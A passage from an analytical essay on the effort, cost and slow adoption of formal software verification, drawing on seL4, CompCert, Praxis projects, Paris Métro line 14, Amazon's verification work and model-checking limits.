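The study also shows that two experts can write very different amounts of proof for the same task. To find the common elements of two arrays, one F* user reused existing lemmas and finished with 30 lines in about 14 minutes. Another proved several facts about sorted lists from scratch and wrote 97 lines, more than three times as many, but took only about 5 minutes longer.

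### Effort grows with proof size, and proof size with the square

Such differences tend to average out over larger pieces of work. Staples, Jeffery and Andronick (2014) studied nine projects related to the seL4 verification and found that effort in person-weeks grew linearly with lines of proof. The relationship was strong for both whole projects and individuals. According to Klein and colleagues, the size of the finished work accounted for 91% of the variation in effort between projects.

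CompCert was written at roughly the same rate as seL4's proofs. The seL4 proofs come to 15,000 lines per person-year (165,000 lines over 11 person-years). Leroy's back-end comes to about 19,000, counting code and specifications as well, and the larger CompCert of 2011 to 12,500. Two projects are weak evidence, and they used different proof assistants, but the similarity is surprising given how little a kernel and a compiler have in common.

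However, the size of a proof grows faster than the size of the statement it proves. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) measured the size of a formal statement by the number of different definitions it involves, and found a consistent quadratic relationship between that and the size of its proof. A statement twice as large therefore needs a proof about four times as long. The statements (15,018 of them, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation*) came from four parts of the seL4 verification and two other Isabelle projects.

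A plausible reason for the square is that a proof has to check each fact that must always be true against each operation that could make it false, and a larger system has more of both. Ten facts and ten operations make 100 combinations, and twenty of each make 400.

Staples, Kolanski and colleagues (2013) found that specification length in seL4 increases with code length, and Klein and colleagues describe this relationship as linear. If specifications grow in proportion to code, proofs grow with the square of specification length, and effort grows in proportion to proof length, then proving effort grows with the square of a system's size. If building effort grows only in proportion to size, the ratio of proving to building effort also grows in proportion to size. An equally interconnected kernel twice as large as seL4 would then have a ratio of about 10 instead of 5. At ten times the size,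 the specifications and proofs would take 1,150 person-years and the ratio would exceed 50.

That conclusion goes well beyond the data. In most cases the quadratic relationship is much weaker unless researchers first remove the details of each statement that its proof doesn't use, and they can do this exactly only once the proof exists. A later study of the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public library of Isabelle proofs, found a good fit in only about 50 of some 200 entries, although the entries that fitted best were mostly about software. Klein and colleagues also point out that the size of a single statement isn't the size of a system's specification, and that nobody had yet shown that the two are correlated.

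Heiser's figures allow a crude test of whether proof length grows with the square of specification length across whole systems. The specification of seL4 is 2.9 times as long as SeKVM's, so the quadratic rule predicts a proof 8.3 times as long, and the actual proof is 6.9 times as long. CertiKOS doesn't fit, because its specification is shorter than SeKVM's and its proof is four times as long. One possible reason is that CertiKOS runs several activities at once, which makes proofs much harder without necessarily lengthening the specification. Among the systems verified with automated provers, Ironclad and the second Verus system follow a common curve well below that of seL4 and SeKVM. Heiser puts the gap at about a factor of five in favour of automated provers, but doesn't claim that either curve is predictive and notes that these tools can handle only much simpler specifications. People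 wrote all of these proofs, so the comparison is not evidence about AI.

### Splitting a system into modules

If the work of proving grows with the square of the specification's size, engineers can avoid much of it by dividing a system into parts and proving each separately. In Heiser's arithmetic, verifying a whole system with a specification of size S takes work V = c × S², where c is a constant.

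1. Divide the system into k modules of equal size, each with a specification of size S/k.
2. Verifying one module takes c × (S/k)² = V/k².
3. Verifying all k modules takes k × V/k² = V/k.

Ten modules would thus reduce the effort from 11.5 person-years to 1.15. Heiser calls this vastly oversimplified. Modules differ in size, each needs a specification of how it interacts with the others, and someone has to prove that the modules together do what the whole system should.

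The extra specification can cancel the saving. If dividing the system into four modules doubles the total specification, the work is 4 × c × (2S/4)² = c × S², the same as before. In general, dividing a system into k modules reduces the work only if the total specification grows by a factor of less than √k and the saving exceeds the work of proving that the modules fit together.

If engineers build larger systems by adding more modules of a fixed size, and the interfaces remain simple, doubling the system doubles the work of verifying it. The ratio of proving effort to programming effort then stays constant. So the quadratic rule leads to a widening gap only for systems that engineers can't divide this way.

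CompCert is close to the favourable case. Its back-end compiles a program in a series of passes, each translating it from one intermediate language into the next, and Leroy proved separately that each pass preserves the program's meaning. The hardest passes took 2,000 to 3,000 lines each, including code, and most of the simpler ones took fewer than 1,500. Someone can add a pass without reconsidering the others. For a few difficult steps, such as deciding which values to keep in the processor's registers, CompCert uses unverified code and checks each result, which is the certificate method applied inside a compiler.

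The seL4 kernel is close to the opposite case. For instance, it keeps its scheduling queues as lists in which each element points to its neighbours. To prove that these links are always correct, the team had to examine the functions that change the queues and also show that no other pointer operation anywhere in the kernel could damage them. Object deletion was even harder to verify. Before the kernel reuses a block of memory, it makes one quick local check that nothing still depends on the contents. To prove that this check is sufficient, the team needed a chain of invariants about all the references in the kernel's memory.

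This interconnection results from how people design microkernels. To keep the privileged code small, they move everything they can into separate programs. Heiser describes a microkernel as what remains after all the easy parts have been removed. In his experience, systems described as similar to seL4 but more modular have always given up some generality or performance. In April 2025 he therefore did not expect anyone to verify a system truly like seL4 with much less work soon.

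The parts that designers move out of the kernel should be easier to prove. Toby reported in 2015 that the team could already greatly reduce the work of verifying file systems by designing the programming language and proof tools together. Toby also noted that file systems have less internal coupling than a microkernel.

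## Was proof ever cheaper than the alternatives?

Proving seL4 correct took about five times as much work as building it. That ratio is evidence of a lag only if another way of getting the same confidence takes less work. The published studies compare proof with security certification, ordinary development and testing.

### Dollars per line of code

Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* gives three costs per line of code for seL4: about $700 for the whole project, which took 25 person-years; less than $350 for the 12 person-years spent verifying the kernel itself; and about $230 for a repeat by the same team, which would take 8 person-years. All three imply roughly $250,000 per person-year, so they differ only in how much work they include.

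*Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014) puts the cost per line at $362 for the correctness proof and another $78 for the later security proofs. *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post on the microkerneldude blog, gives a total of less than $400 per line for design, code and proof.

The cost of proof is usually compared with the cost of certification at EAL6, the second highest of the seven Common Criteria levels. As a rule of thumb, EAL6 certification costs $1,000 per line of code.

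| Work | Dollars per line | What the figure includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, whole project | 700 | Kernel proof, tools, libraries, abandoned models | Certification |
| seL4, kernel proof | Under 350 | Verification of this kernel | Tools and libraries |
| seL4, 2016 post | Under 400 | Design, code and correctness proof | Tools and libraries |
| EAL6 | 1,000 | Design, code, validation, evaluation and certification | Proof of the code |
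| Pistachio, implied by the 2016 post | Under 130–200 | Design and code | Any assurance claim, later bug-hunting |

The $1,000 pays for a certificate, which the seL4 proof does not provide. A vendor who needs one still has to pay for an evaluation, although the certifying authority might accept the proof in place of some of that work. But EAL6 requires only a semi-formal model of the design and an informal argument that the code matches it, so it gives less confidence in the code than the proof does. Klein admits that the comparison is "not entirely fair", because certification mostly concerns security properties and involves more than verification. But he argues that full correctness is at least as hard to prove as a specific security property, and that verification is the most expensive part of certification.

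The rule of thumb is also weak evidence. *Verification and seL4* (Heiser, 2023) credits it to Green Hills, which sells a high-assurance kernel. According to the 2016 post, it was the company's own estimate for that kernel, made about ten years earlier. The seL4 group has also used a figure ten times as high. *8,700 LoC 1 Microkernel 0 Bugs* (Heiser, 2009) put EAL6 certification of a kernel of seL4's size at $87 million, or $10,000 per line, compared with $6 million for the proof project. At the $1,000 per line that Trustworthy Systems uses, certification would cost $8.7 million. Depending on which figure is used, the proof cost about a fifteenth as much as certification or about 70% as much.

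The comparison with Pistachio, an ordinary kernel from Karlsruhe, is more informative because a similar university team built it. According to the 2016 post, Pistachio cost between a third and half as much per line as seL4. The Pistachio figure leaves out the later bug-hunting that a proof largely avoids, so the gap over a kernel's whole life is probably smaller. Potts and colleagues estimate that repeating the seL4 proof would cost about $200 per line, which they call comparable to the cost of low-assurance software. Three of the six authors worked for General Dynamics, which planned to put seL4 in its products, and the other three had worked on seL4.

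### Proof and testing on a ship's helicopter system

SHOLIS tells the crew of a naval ship whether conditions are safe for a helicopter to take off or land. Praxis, a British software company, wrote it in the 1990s under a Ministry of Defence standard that required formal methods. King, Hammond and colleagues report in *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (2000) that SHOLIS took 19 person-years and has 27,000 lines of Ada, not counting annotations and comments.

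The engineers wrote a 300-page specification in English and Z, a mathematical notation. They proved about 150 facts about the specification and part of the design, for instance that an operation covers every case it should and that the system gives a warning when sensor readings exceed the limits. They then wrote the program in SPARK, a restricted form of Ada with annotations. The SPARK tools generated about 9,000 formulas to prove from the annotated code, and proved 6,800 of them automatically.

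*The Value of Verification* (King, Hammond and colleagues, 1999), an earlier paper on the project, gives each phase's share of the effort and of the faults found. The last column below is calculated from those shares.

| Phase | Share of effort (%) | Share of faults found (%) | Faults per unit of effort, relative to unit testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about the Z documents | 2.5 | 16 | 10 |
| Proof about the code | 4 | 5.5 | 2.1 |
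| Unit testing (of separate parts) | 25 | 16 | 1 |
| Integration testing | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| System validation testing | 9.5 | 21.5 | 3.5 |
| Acceptance testing | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Specification, design and coding took 24.5% of the effort. Proving took about 0.27 times as much effort as those three activities, and testing took 1.5 times as much, which is within the range of 1 to 2 that Hoare's figures implied in 1969.

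The Z proofs had the advantage of coming first, when more faults were left to find, although two teams had already reviewed the specification. King and colleagues also compared the provers with testers who were deriving test cases from the same document at the same time. With similar effort, the provers found 50 faults in the specification and the testers found four. This is the best evidence from SHOLIS that proof can find faults with less effort than other methods.

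The code proofs had the opposite disadvantage, because most of them began after the team had finished much of the unit testing. The proofs still found one serious bug, which a developer could reproduce by pressing a few buttons. However, the unit and integration tests found faults in fixed-point arithmetic that the SPARK proof model couldn't express. System validation often exposed misunderstood requirements, which can remain even when code matches its specification perfectly. King and colleagues had not analysed how severe the faults were, and considered the total of 330 too small to be conclusive.

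The SHOLIS team did the proofs in addition to the tests, so its figures don't show that proof reduced the total cost. But they suggest that the team would have found more faults by moving some of its effort from unit testing to proof.

### Other systems from the same company

Praxis called its method correctness by construction. Its engineers wrote a precise specification, moved towards the code in small steps and checked each step before taking the next. The company published these figures for four systems:

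| System | Year | Lines of code | Lines per person-day | Faults per thousand lines after delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDIS, air traffic information | 1992 | 197,000 | 13 | 0.75 |
| SHOLIS | 1997 | 27,000 | 7 | 0.22 |
| MULTOS CA, smart card security | 1999 | 100,000 | 28 | 0.04 |
| Tokeneer, identity station | 2003 | 10,000 | 38 | 0 |

For comparison, seL4 was produced at about 3 lines of code per person-day, assuming 220 working days a year. This counts the effort spent on the kernel and its own specifications and proofs, but not on the reusable tools.

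CDIS, which displays information to air traffic controllers in London, took about 15,500 person-days. Praxis specified it formally but did very little proof. Shari Lawrence Pfleeger and Les Hatton analysed its records independently in 1997 and found no compelling quantitative evidence that formal design alone had produced better code than informal design. The delivered system was reliable, and they thought the formal specification had helped by leading to simple, independent modules that were easy to test. CDIS is therefore evidence for combining precise specification with testing, but it provides little evidence about the cost of proof.

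The US National Security Agency (NSA) commissioned Tokeneer to find out whether a supplier could meet EAL5 at a reasonable cost. The system checks a person's smart card and fingerprint before unlocking the door to a secure room. *Engineering the Tokeneer Enclave Protection Software* (Barnes, Chapman and colleagues, 2006) reports that three people working part-time built it in 260 person-days. The core has 9,939 lines of code. Independent testers simulated a year of use and found no faults in it, only two omissions in the user manual.

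The productivity figure of 38 lines a day is too high. The 260 days exclude the independent testers' work, so system testing makes up only 4% of the recorded effort, against about 25% on other Praxis projects. At the usual 25%, productivity would fall to about 30 lines a day. *A Look at Zero-Defect Code* (2008) also points out that the code contains many near-identical lines, which raise the line count. For instance, changing the name of the log files would require edits in 17 places.

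In *Industrial case study* (Croxford 2006), Randolph Johnson of the NSA endorses the method, saying it produces code "at lower cost than traditional methods". Johnson also co-wrote the report with Barnes. But the NSA did not pay a second company to build Tokeneer conventionally, so the project provides no cost to compare with.

### Unit tests replaced by proof on Paris Métro line 14

Line 14 of the Paris Métro is the clearest case of a developer using proof to save work elsewhere. The line opened in October 1998 with driverless trains, and Matra Transport developed its safety-critical software with the B method. In B, engineers start with an abstract model and refine it in steps until a tool can translate it into code. Each step generates formulas to prove.

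Behm and colleagues described the project in 1999. Matra wrote about 115,000 lines of B, which became 86,000 lines of Ada. Tools proved about 92% of the roughly 27,800 formulas the method generated, and people proved the rest interactively in about seven person-months. The seL4 team spent 11 person-years on proofs for a tenth as much code. But the seven person-months exclude the work of writing and refining the models, which in B includes much of what makes the proofs easy.

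Matra did not unit-test the proved code, and later testing found no errors in it. On SHOLIS, unit testing had taken a quarter of the effort, almost four times as much as all the proofs. If the proportions were at all similar at Matra, proof took less effort than the unit tests it replaced. However, the engineers who reported this result worked for the company that had chosen the method, and nobody built the same system with unit tests for comparison.

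### Why these proofs took so much less work

The specification accounts for only a little of the difference from seL4. Praxis would have written the Z specification for SHOLIS anyway, and most of its earlier projects with Z had included no proof. King and colleagues therefore don't count the specification as proof work. But writing it took only 5% of the total effort, and counting it raises the ratio from 0.27 to only about 0.6.

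The choice of language matters more. The designers of SPARK made programs easier to analyse by leaving out pointers, recursion and concurrent tasks. Much of the hardest work on seL4 was proving that references between objects in memory always stay valid, and a language without pointers largely avoids that problem.

The Praxis teams also proved much less. Of the 9,000 formulas for the SHOLIS code, 5,900 served only to show that the program would never divide by zero, overflow or go outside a permitted range. The tools could generate these without extra annotations and proved 84% of them automatically. The team proved functional correctness only for safety-critical code, and even there it proved only selected safety properties at the top level of the program. A full description would have been unmanageable, since one procedure lower down needed a condition 315 lines long.

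The Z proofs took little time partly because people wrote them as careful arguments for human reviewers. The SHOLIS team produced about 500 pages in roughly half a person-year, or about five pages per working day. On Tokeneer, Croxford says the team proved some of the security properties of the code and a sample of the steps from specification to design. Cristiá and Rossi (2020), in *An Automatically Verified Prototype of the Tokeneer ID Station Specification*, report that the original team had not machine-checked its proofs about the specification. Cristiá and Rossi proved 523 formulas about it automatically. They also note that the original team's formula for the most important security property did not fully express what the team meant, because the property concerns long sequences of events and Z describes one step at a time.

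Finally, the engineers wrote code that was easy to prove. SHOLIS runs as a single process on one processor, and King and colleagues doubted that they could have achieved as much on a heavily distributed system. The SHOLIS programmers learned that a separate statement for each value was sometimes easier to prove than a loop. A similar habit may explain some of the repetition in Tokeneer. If so, making the program easier to prove also made it harder to change.

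The seL4 group later tried this approach on file systems. It designed Cogent, a restricted language whose compiler produces C code together with a proof that the C matches the Cogent program. According to *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff*, verifying two file system functions, with only 500 lines in total, took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4. Some of the saving came from the file system's more modular design. The Cogent file systems used about twice as much processor time as versions written by hand in C.

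### What controlled experiments add

Most of these comparisons come from people who sold or developed the method, and none had a control group. A LessWrong post, *please measure verification burden*, describes the evidence on human proof effort as "unprincipled anecdotes and massive confidence intervals on napkins". The SHOLIS records are better, but they cover only one project.

*Comments on Formal Methods Application* (Berry, 2003) discusses a controlled experiment with students in which all the programs from teams trained in formal methods passed a set of six tests, compared with 45.5% of those from the control group. The two groups had begun with similar scores on a standardised test of ability, but they may have differed in motivation. The result concerns the quality of the programs, not their cost.

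*Producing More Reliable Software* (Widmaier, Smidts and Huang, 2000) describes a more realistic experiment. A customer gave two companies the same specification for a badge reader, with the same deadline and generous budget. One company used a conventional process with a high maturity rating, and the other used a formal method that generated code automatically. The target was for 99% of transactions to succeed without a critical failure. The success rate was 77% for the formal team's program and 56% for the conventional team's.

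The formal team spent more than twice as many hours on requirements as the conventional team, and Widmaier and colleagues credit that extra time for its better result. The formal team had planned to prove facts about its specification, but it ran out of time after a bug in the code generator delayed the project. The experiment therefore compares formal specification without proof to conventional development, with only one team using each method.

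The experiment also shows how misleading cost per line can be. Barnes and colleagues say that the Praxis approach costs less per line than traditional object-oriented development. They cite two works, one of which is a later paper by Smidts, Huang and Widmaier, apparently about this experiment. The conventional team delivered 296 lines, and the formal team's generator produced 3,986. The conventional program therefore cost about 13 times as much per line, although both companies had the same budget to build the same badge reader.

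## How long did verification methods take to come into use?

Floyd's paper on program proof was 31 years old when Paris Métro line 14 opened in 1998 with proofs in place of unit tests. The delay is 22 years if measured to SACEM, an earlier Paris train-control system that went into service on the RER A line in 1989. Guiho and Hennebert described in 1990 how engineers had checked SACEM's safety-critical code with proofs in Hoare's style. The delays differ because SACEM was an early industrial product with proved code, whereas Matra had made proof part of its normal process by the time line 14 opened.

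### From first paper to ordinary practice

Patrick and Radhia Cousot published the theory of abstract interpretation in 1977. A tool based on it approximates the values of variables, for example with ranges. This lets it cover every run of a program at once, but it also raises some false alarms. The first Ariane 5 rocket failed in 1996 because a number was too large for the space reserved for it. French researchers then used abstract interpretation to check the flight software, as Lacan and colleagues reported in 1998. In 2003 the analyser Astrée proved that the primary flight-control program of the Airbus A340 was free of such run-time errors.

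Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson introduced model checking in 1981. In 1992 a group at Carnegie Mellon University used it to find errors in Futurebus+, a published standard for connecting the parts of a computer. IBM's chip designers had their own model checker, RuleBase, by 1996. Intel's Pentium division bug of 1994 had given other chip makers a reason to adopt model checking too.

Software verification took longer to come into use. In 2001, Thomas Ball and Sriram Rajamani of Microsoft presented SLAM, which checks whether a device driver follows the rules for calling Windows, such as never acquiring the same lock twice. Microsoft shipped it to driver developers in 2006 as Static Driver Verifier. Also in 2001, Peter O'Hearn, John Reynolds and Hongseok Yang set out separation logic, which lets a proof about one part of a computer's memory ignore the rest. Facebook bought a start-up that had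 built Infer, a tool based on this logic, and began running it on its own code in 2014.

Leslie Lamport published the logic behind TLA+, a language for specifying designs, in 1994. Engineers at Compaq had used TLA+ on a multiprocessor by 1999. Amazon Web Services began using it in 2011 and had seven teams using it by 2015, according to *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*.

| Method | First paper | First industrial product | Years | Ordinary practice in one company | Years |
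|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program proof | 1967 | 1989, SACEM | 22 | 1998, Matra | 31 |
| Abstract interpretation | 1977 | 1998, Ariane 5 | 21 | 2003, Airbus | 26 |
| Model checking | 1981 | 1992, Futurebus+ | 11 | 1996, IBM | 15 |
| TLA+ | 1994 | 1999, Compaq | 5 | 2015, Amazon | 21 |
| SLAM | 2001 | 2006, Microsoft | 5 | 2006, Microsoft | 5 |
| Separation logic | 2001 | 2014, Facebook | 13 | 2014, Facebook | 13 |

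Verification methods took an average of about 13 years to reach a first product and 18.5 years to become ordinary practice in one company. The delay is much longer when measured to wide use across the industry. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020) reports that tools for developing formal proofs about programs had existed for over 40 years but had "only recently seen wide practical use". If that puts wide use at about 2020, program proof took 53 years to reach it.

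The start date matters as much. SLAM, a model checker, came into use five years after its own first paper but 25 years after Clarke and Emerson's paper on model checking. Infer came into use 13 years after the first paper on separation logic and 45 years after Hoare's 1969 paper, which introduced the logic that separation logic extends. The later methods look faster partly because their inventors could build on the earlier ones. Still, these dates give no sign that newer methods take longer to come into use, as they would if the gap were widening. The table leaves out every method that never reached a product, so it understates how long a typical idea takes.

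### Did techniques for building spread any faster?

A delay of 18.5 years is evidence that assurance lags only if techniques for building software spread faster. *Software Technology Maturation* (Redwine and Riddle, 1985) studied how long many kinds of software techniques took to mature, including compiler construction, structured programming, Unix, cost models and formal verification.

They divided each history into six phases, from basic research to popularisation. Pfleeger (1998) reports in *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering* that concepts took an average of 17 years to go from formulation to being ready for popularisation, with a range of 11 to 23 years. That end point lies somewhere between the first industrial product and wide use, so the verification methods in the table took about as long as software techniques in general.

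*Software Technology Maturation and Software Security* (Locklear, 2019) gives the years in which individual techniques became popular: compiler construction in 1975, structured programming in 1976 and Unix in 1982. Formal verification had not become popular by 1985, 18 years after Floyd's paper. Neither had abstract data types (a technique for organising programs) or software cost models, so verification was not an obvious outlier at that time.

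Verification methods reached their first industrial users at a normal pace and then spread unusually slowly. Redwine and Riddle found that techniques took an average of 7.5 years to become widely available after they were developed. The first tools for developing machine-checked proofs date from 1972, so by Ringer and colleagues' account, these tools took more than 40 years to become widely available.

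Some techniques for building software also took decades to come into use. John McCarthy described garbage collection, the automatic recovery of unused memory, in 1960, and it reached most commercial programmers with Java in 1995. Source control, which records every version of a program's files, dates from 1972. Coding Horror's *Fifty Years of Software Development* estimates that it was not widespread until 1999, though this is one programmer's judgement.

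Pfleeger criticizes Redwine and Riddle for two choices that affect the comparison. They counted processes, standards and products alike as technologies, so their average mixes very different things. They also measured popularity as a share of the whole software community, first 40% and then 70%, although many techniques suit only part of it. A full proof of correctness makes little sense for a program that its owner will replace next month. If proof suits only makers of train controls, aircraft and security software, the population behind the 53-year figure includes many people who had no reason to adopt proof.

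Software developers were often slow to adopt good practice outside verification too. Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, concluded that practitioners ignored the field's recent lessons about half the time. Yet companies often adopted software-building techniques on much less evidence. Pfleeger notes that many teams were writing Java while its standard was still changing. She also describes a survey in which Marvin Zelkowitz asked people inside and outside NASA which five of 200 technologies had affected their work most. Of the 44 who replied, 27 named workstations and PCs and 21 named object-oriented technology. Inspection, in which colleagues read the code, was the only checking method among the leading answers, with seven mentions.

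### Fifteen years of verification at Amazon

The spread of a method is only indirect evidence about delay, because a system can lack assurance long after a suitable method exists. Amazon's record shows how long individual systems went without assurance.

Amazon's use of formal methods began with Chris Newcombe, an engineer who was dissatisfied with the bugs that persisted in distributed systems, where many computers share a task. He did not consider formal methods at first because they were widely thought to suit only tiny problems and to return little for the effort. He reconsidered after reading a paper by Pamela Zave, who had used a specification language called Alloy to find serious bugs in Chord, a well-regarded protocol from MIT. Newcombe tried Alloy but found that it could not express some of the data structures Amazon needed. He then came across TLA+ in the appendix of a paper by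 Lamport.

Colleagues were hard to persuade, since engineers had almost no spare time for new methods "unless compelled by need". That need arose with DynamoDB, a database that Amazon launched in January 2012. An engineer learned TLA+ and specified the database's replication and fault-tolerance design in a couple of weeks. The model checker then found a sequence of failures and recoveries that could lose customers' data. The shortest such sequence had 35 steps, and design reviews, code reviews and extensive testing had not caught the bug.

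In 2015 Amazon's engineers reported using TLA+ on ten large systems and said that colleagues at every level could get useful results in two to three weeks. Schwiderski-Grosche (2023), a programme manager at AWS, reported dozens of projects. But Brooker and Desai write in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* that many engineers struggled with TLA+ as its use expanded beyond the first teams. The early users had largely chosen the method themselves, so their two to three weeks were a poor guide to how long others would need. Since 2019 Amazon has developed P, in which programmers describe a design as machines that exchange messages, much as they already think about their services.

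In some cases assurance was ready by the time a system came into use. Amazon's storage service S3 had run since 2006 with a weak guarantee that allowed a program to briefly read an old version of a file. Before Amazon strengthened the guarantee in 2020, the team modelled the new protocol in P and removed several design bugs. Cedar, a language for access rules that Amazon introduced in 2023, came with proofs of security properties. In both cases, the proofs and model checks covered a design or a reference version, and Amazon relied on testing for the production code.

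Verification took much longer to reach older systems. Amazon's authorization engine decides whether to allow each request to the company's cloud services, more than a billion times a second. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues write in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (2025) that the engine had been in use for about a decade when they decided, in 2019, that tests and reviews were reaching their limit. The verified replacement went live in early 2024, roughly 15 years after the original.

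Customers had some assurance throughout that time. The new engine's specification describes the old engine's behaviour, and the team ran both engines on production traffic until they agreed on 10¹⁵ requests. The team wanted to preserve what the old engine did, so it evidently trusted most of it. But it could not change the engine with the same confidence, and being able to do so became more valuable as the number of services grew.

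The latest case is Nitro, the system that has kept Amazon's cloud customers apart since 2017. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a new component with a proof that one customer's virtual machine cannot read or change another's data. The proof covers the core operations for starting, running and stopping a virtual machine. InfoQ's *AWS Graviton5 Reaches General Availability with 192 Cores* (2026) dates the component's release to June 2026, about nine years after Nitro came into use.

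### Security ratings that came too late

Unlike Amazon, which could decide for itself when a system was ready, vendors who sold secure computers to the US government in the 1980s also had to wait for an official rating. The Defense Department's 1983 criteria, known as the Orange Book, set ratings from D, for minimal protection, up to A1. An A1 system needed a formal specification of its design and a proof that the design obeyed a model of the security policy. As a reviewer noted in a report by the contractor IITRI (1987), the Orange Book discussed proof of the code itself only for systems beyond A1.

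Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest computer makers, began work in 1981 on a security kernel for its VAX machines, aiming for an A1 rating. The kernel would let several operating systems run on one VAX while preventing users of one from reading secret data in another. Paul Karger and colleagues described the project in a 1991 retrospective. The kernel ran well enough for the developers to do much of their own work on it. But Digital cancelled the unreleased product in 1990, after nine years, because it expected too few customers. Export controls on highly secure systems reduced the market further.

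Even security ratings that required no proof took years. Microsoft released Windows NT 4.0 in 1996, but it did not receive a C2 rating, one of the lower ones, until December 1999, eleven weeks before Windows 2000 went on sale. C2 required only tests and documentation, so the mathematics cannot explain that delay.

The Common Criteria, which replaced the Orange Book, did not solve the problem. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office found that products evaluated under the American part of the scheme did not always meet agencies' needs, and that vendors who did not understand the process caused delays. It also warned that a shortage of staff to validate the results could delay products further. The American scheme later replaced the general assurance levels for commercial products with narrower requirements for each type of product. Evaluation became faster, partly because the new requirements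 called for less assurance.

### Tools, skills and buyers

Donaldson thinks that formal methods had little practical impact because their proofs, algorithms, tools and teams did not scale. Researchers often define and test a method on a small language they invented for the purpose, but commercial code has macros, assembly instructions, calls into other languages and an elaborate build system. The makers of Coverity, a commercial bug-finding tool, found that even parsing the many dialects of C their customers used was a major obstacle. Donaldson adds that universities give researchers too little credit for building tools, which makes that work risky for their careers.

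A lack of skill also slowed adoption, because a company needs a team that has mastered the method. Donaldson disputes Anthony Hall's old claim that any practising engineer knows enough mathematics to write specifications, and many methods also require proofs. The work is also hard to divide, because a small change to the code can force a large change to a proof that someone else wrote.

The authorization engine shows how much time these obstacles can take even when a rich company wants the result. Verification tools for Java could not handle the way the old engine dealt with errors and changed data in memory, so the team rewrote it in Dafny. The rest of the system used Java, but in early 2020 Dafny had no compiler to Java. The first one produced code that was hard to read and could be slow, so the team wrote another. Compilation took a third of the project's effort, the specification, proofs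 and implementation together took another third, and testing and validation took the rest. The paper has 38 authors, including Rustan Leino, the designer of Dafny, and few companies could assemble such a team.

The way a tool fits into people's work can decide whether they use it, whatever the quality of the underlying method. Facebook's experience with Infer comes close to an experiment on this. Dino Distefano and colleagues reported in 2019 that Infer at first ran overnight and produced lists of possible bugs, which developers almost entirely ignored. Facebook then had it comment on each change while the programmer was still working on it. Developers now fixed more than 70% of the reported bugs, although the analysis and its false alarm rate were the same.

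But Digital had the team and a working kernel, and it still cancelled the project. The weak market that Hoare blamed explains this better. Ross Anderson, a security researcher, argued in 2001 that buyers who cannot tell secure from insecure software will not pay extra for security, so vendors have little reason to supply it. Vendors also gain more from releasing a product early than from making sure it is correct. Pfleeger notes that in 1997 half of Hewlett-Packard's revenue came from products it had introduced within the previous two years. A firm like that would lose a great deal by holding a product back for a year to prove it correct.

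Most early adopters had unusually strong reasons to pay for verification. Ariane 5 had exploded, and a wrong signal on a driverless train can kill people. By one estimate from 2003, device drivers caused 85% of reported Windows XP failures, and users tended to blame Microsoft even when another company had written the driver. Regulation also created some demand. The British defence standard behind SHOLIS required formal methods when, as Pfleeger points out, there was little evidence of their benefits. Later revisions of the standard dropped the explicit requirement.

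Redwine and Riddle's list of causes includes both explanations. According to Locklear, they considered a clearly recognised need, training and committed management critical, and thought that techniques spread almost at once where a crucial need already existed. Amazon's experience supports the first claim better than the second. Need got the authorization project started, but it still took four years because the tools were not ready. Weak demand best explains why so few organisations tried proof, while missing tools and skills explain much of the delay for those that did.

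The two causes also reinforced each other, because with few buyers there was little money for tools, and poor tools confirmed the belief that proof was impractical. *Technical Perspective*, a short introduction to Leroy's work on CompCert, says that for 40 years most computer scientists had dismissed the idea of proving programs correct. In surveys that Gleirscher and colleagues review, practitioners called formal methods promising but hard to learn, expensive and difficult to fit into existing processes. Clarke and Jeannette Wing called for better tools and specialist training in the mid-1990s. Some thirty years later, Brooker and Desai still list a steep learning curve and academic tools without user-friendly interfaces as the main barriers.

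The firms that did need verification spent money to overcome some of these barriers. Amazon hired Leino and funds Dafny's development, and Facebook acquired Infer along with the people who created it. This didn't help smaller firms find people with the same skills. But Dafny was already open source before Leino joined Amazon, and Facebook also released Infer as open source, so others could at least start with tools that worked on real code.

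## How large a system could be verified?

The labour of writing proofs limits what people can verify with a proof assistant. A model checker avoids that labour, but even a design that fits on one page can have more states than any computer could list.

### State explosion

Suppose a system has ten components, each with ten possible states. The system then has 10¹⁰, or ten billion, combined states. A computer that examines a million states a second would take just under three hours to examine them all. With twenty such components, the system has 10²⁰ states, and the same computer would need about three million years. This growth in the number of states is called state explosion.

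In *Symbolic Model Checking* (1992), Burch, Clarke and colleagues put the limit for tools that listed states one by one at about 10⁸ reachable states, which eight components can produce if each has ten states. They verified systems with more than 10²⁰ states by storing descriptions of sets of states instead of lists. The description "component 1 is switched off" is the same length whether it covers a hundred states or a trillion.

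They wrote these descriptions as binary decision diagrams (BDDs). A BDD is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the system's variables, always in the same order. Branches merge if they would continue identically. The checker starts with a BDD for the set of initial states and computes from it the states the system can reach in one step. It adds these to the set and repeats until the set stops growing. The set then contains every reachable state, and the checker tests whether any violates the property.

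Burch and colleagues tried this on a simple processor pipeline with four registers. With 12 bits per register, the pipeline had about 1.5 × 10²⁹ reachable states, but the BDD describing its possible steps grew only in proportion to the number of bits. The method worked well because the circuit handles every bit in much the same way and passes little information between them.

The order of the questions can greatly change the size of a BDD. Take the formula "a₁ and b₁, or a₂ and b₂, or ..." with twenty pairs of variables. If the questions about each pair come together, the BDD needs 40 questions. If the questions about the a's all come before those about the b's, it needs about 2.1 million. For multiplication, no order keeps the diagram small, and Burch and colleagues expected their method to fail on a pipeline that could multiply. With BDDs, the regularity of a design therefore matters more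 than its number of states.

### Leaving out detail

Abstraction shrinks the problem by discarding information. To show that a program never divides by zero, a checker might record only whether the divisor is zero, which replaces 2⁶⁴ possible values with two. In the early 1990s Edmund Clarke, Orna Grumberg and David Long combined abstraction with BDDs to verify a pipeline with 64 registers of 64 bits each, which had more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states.

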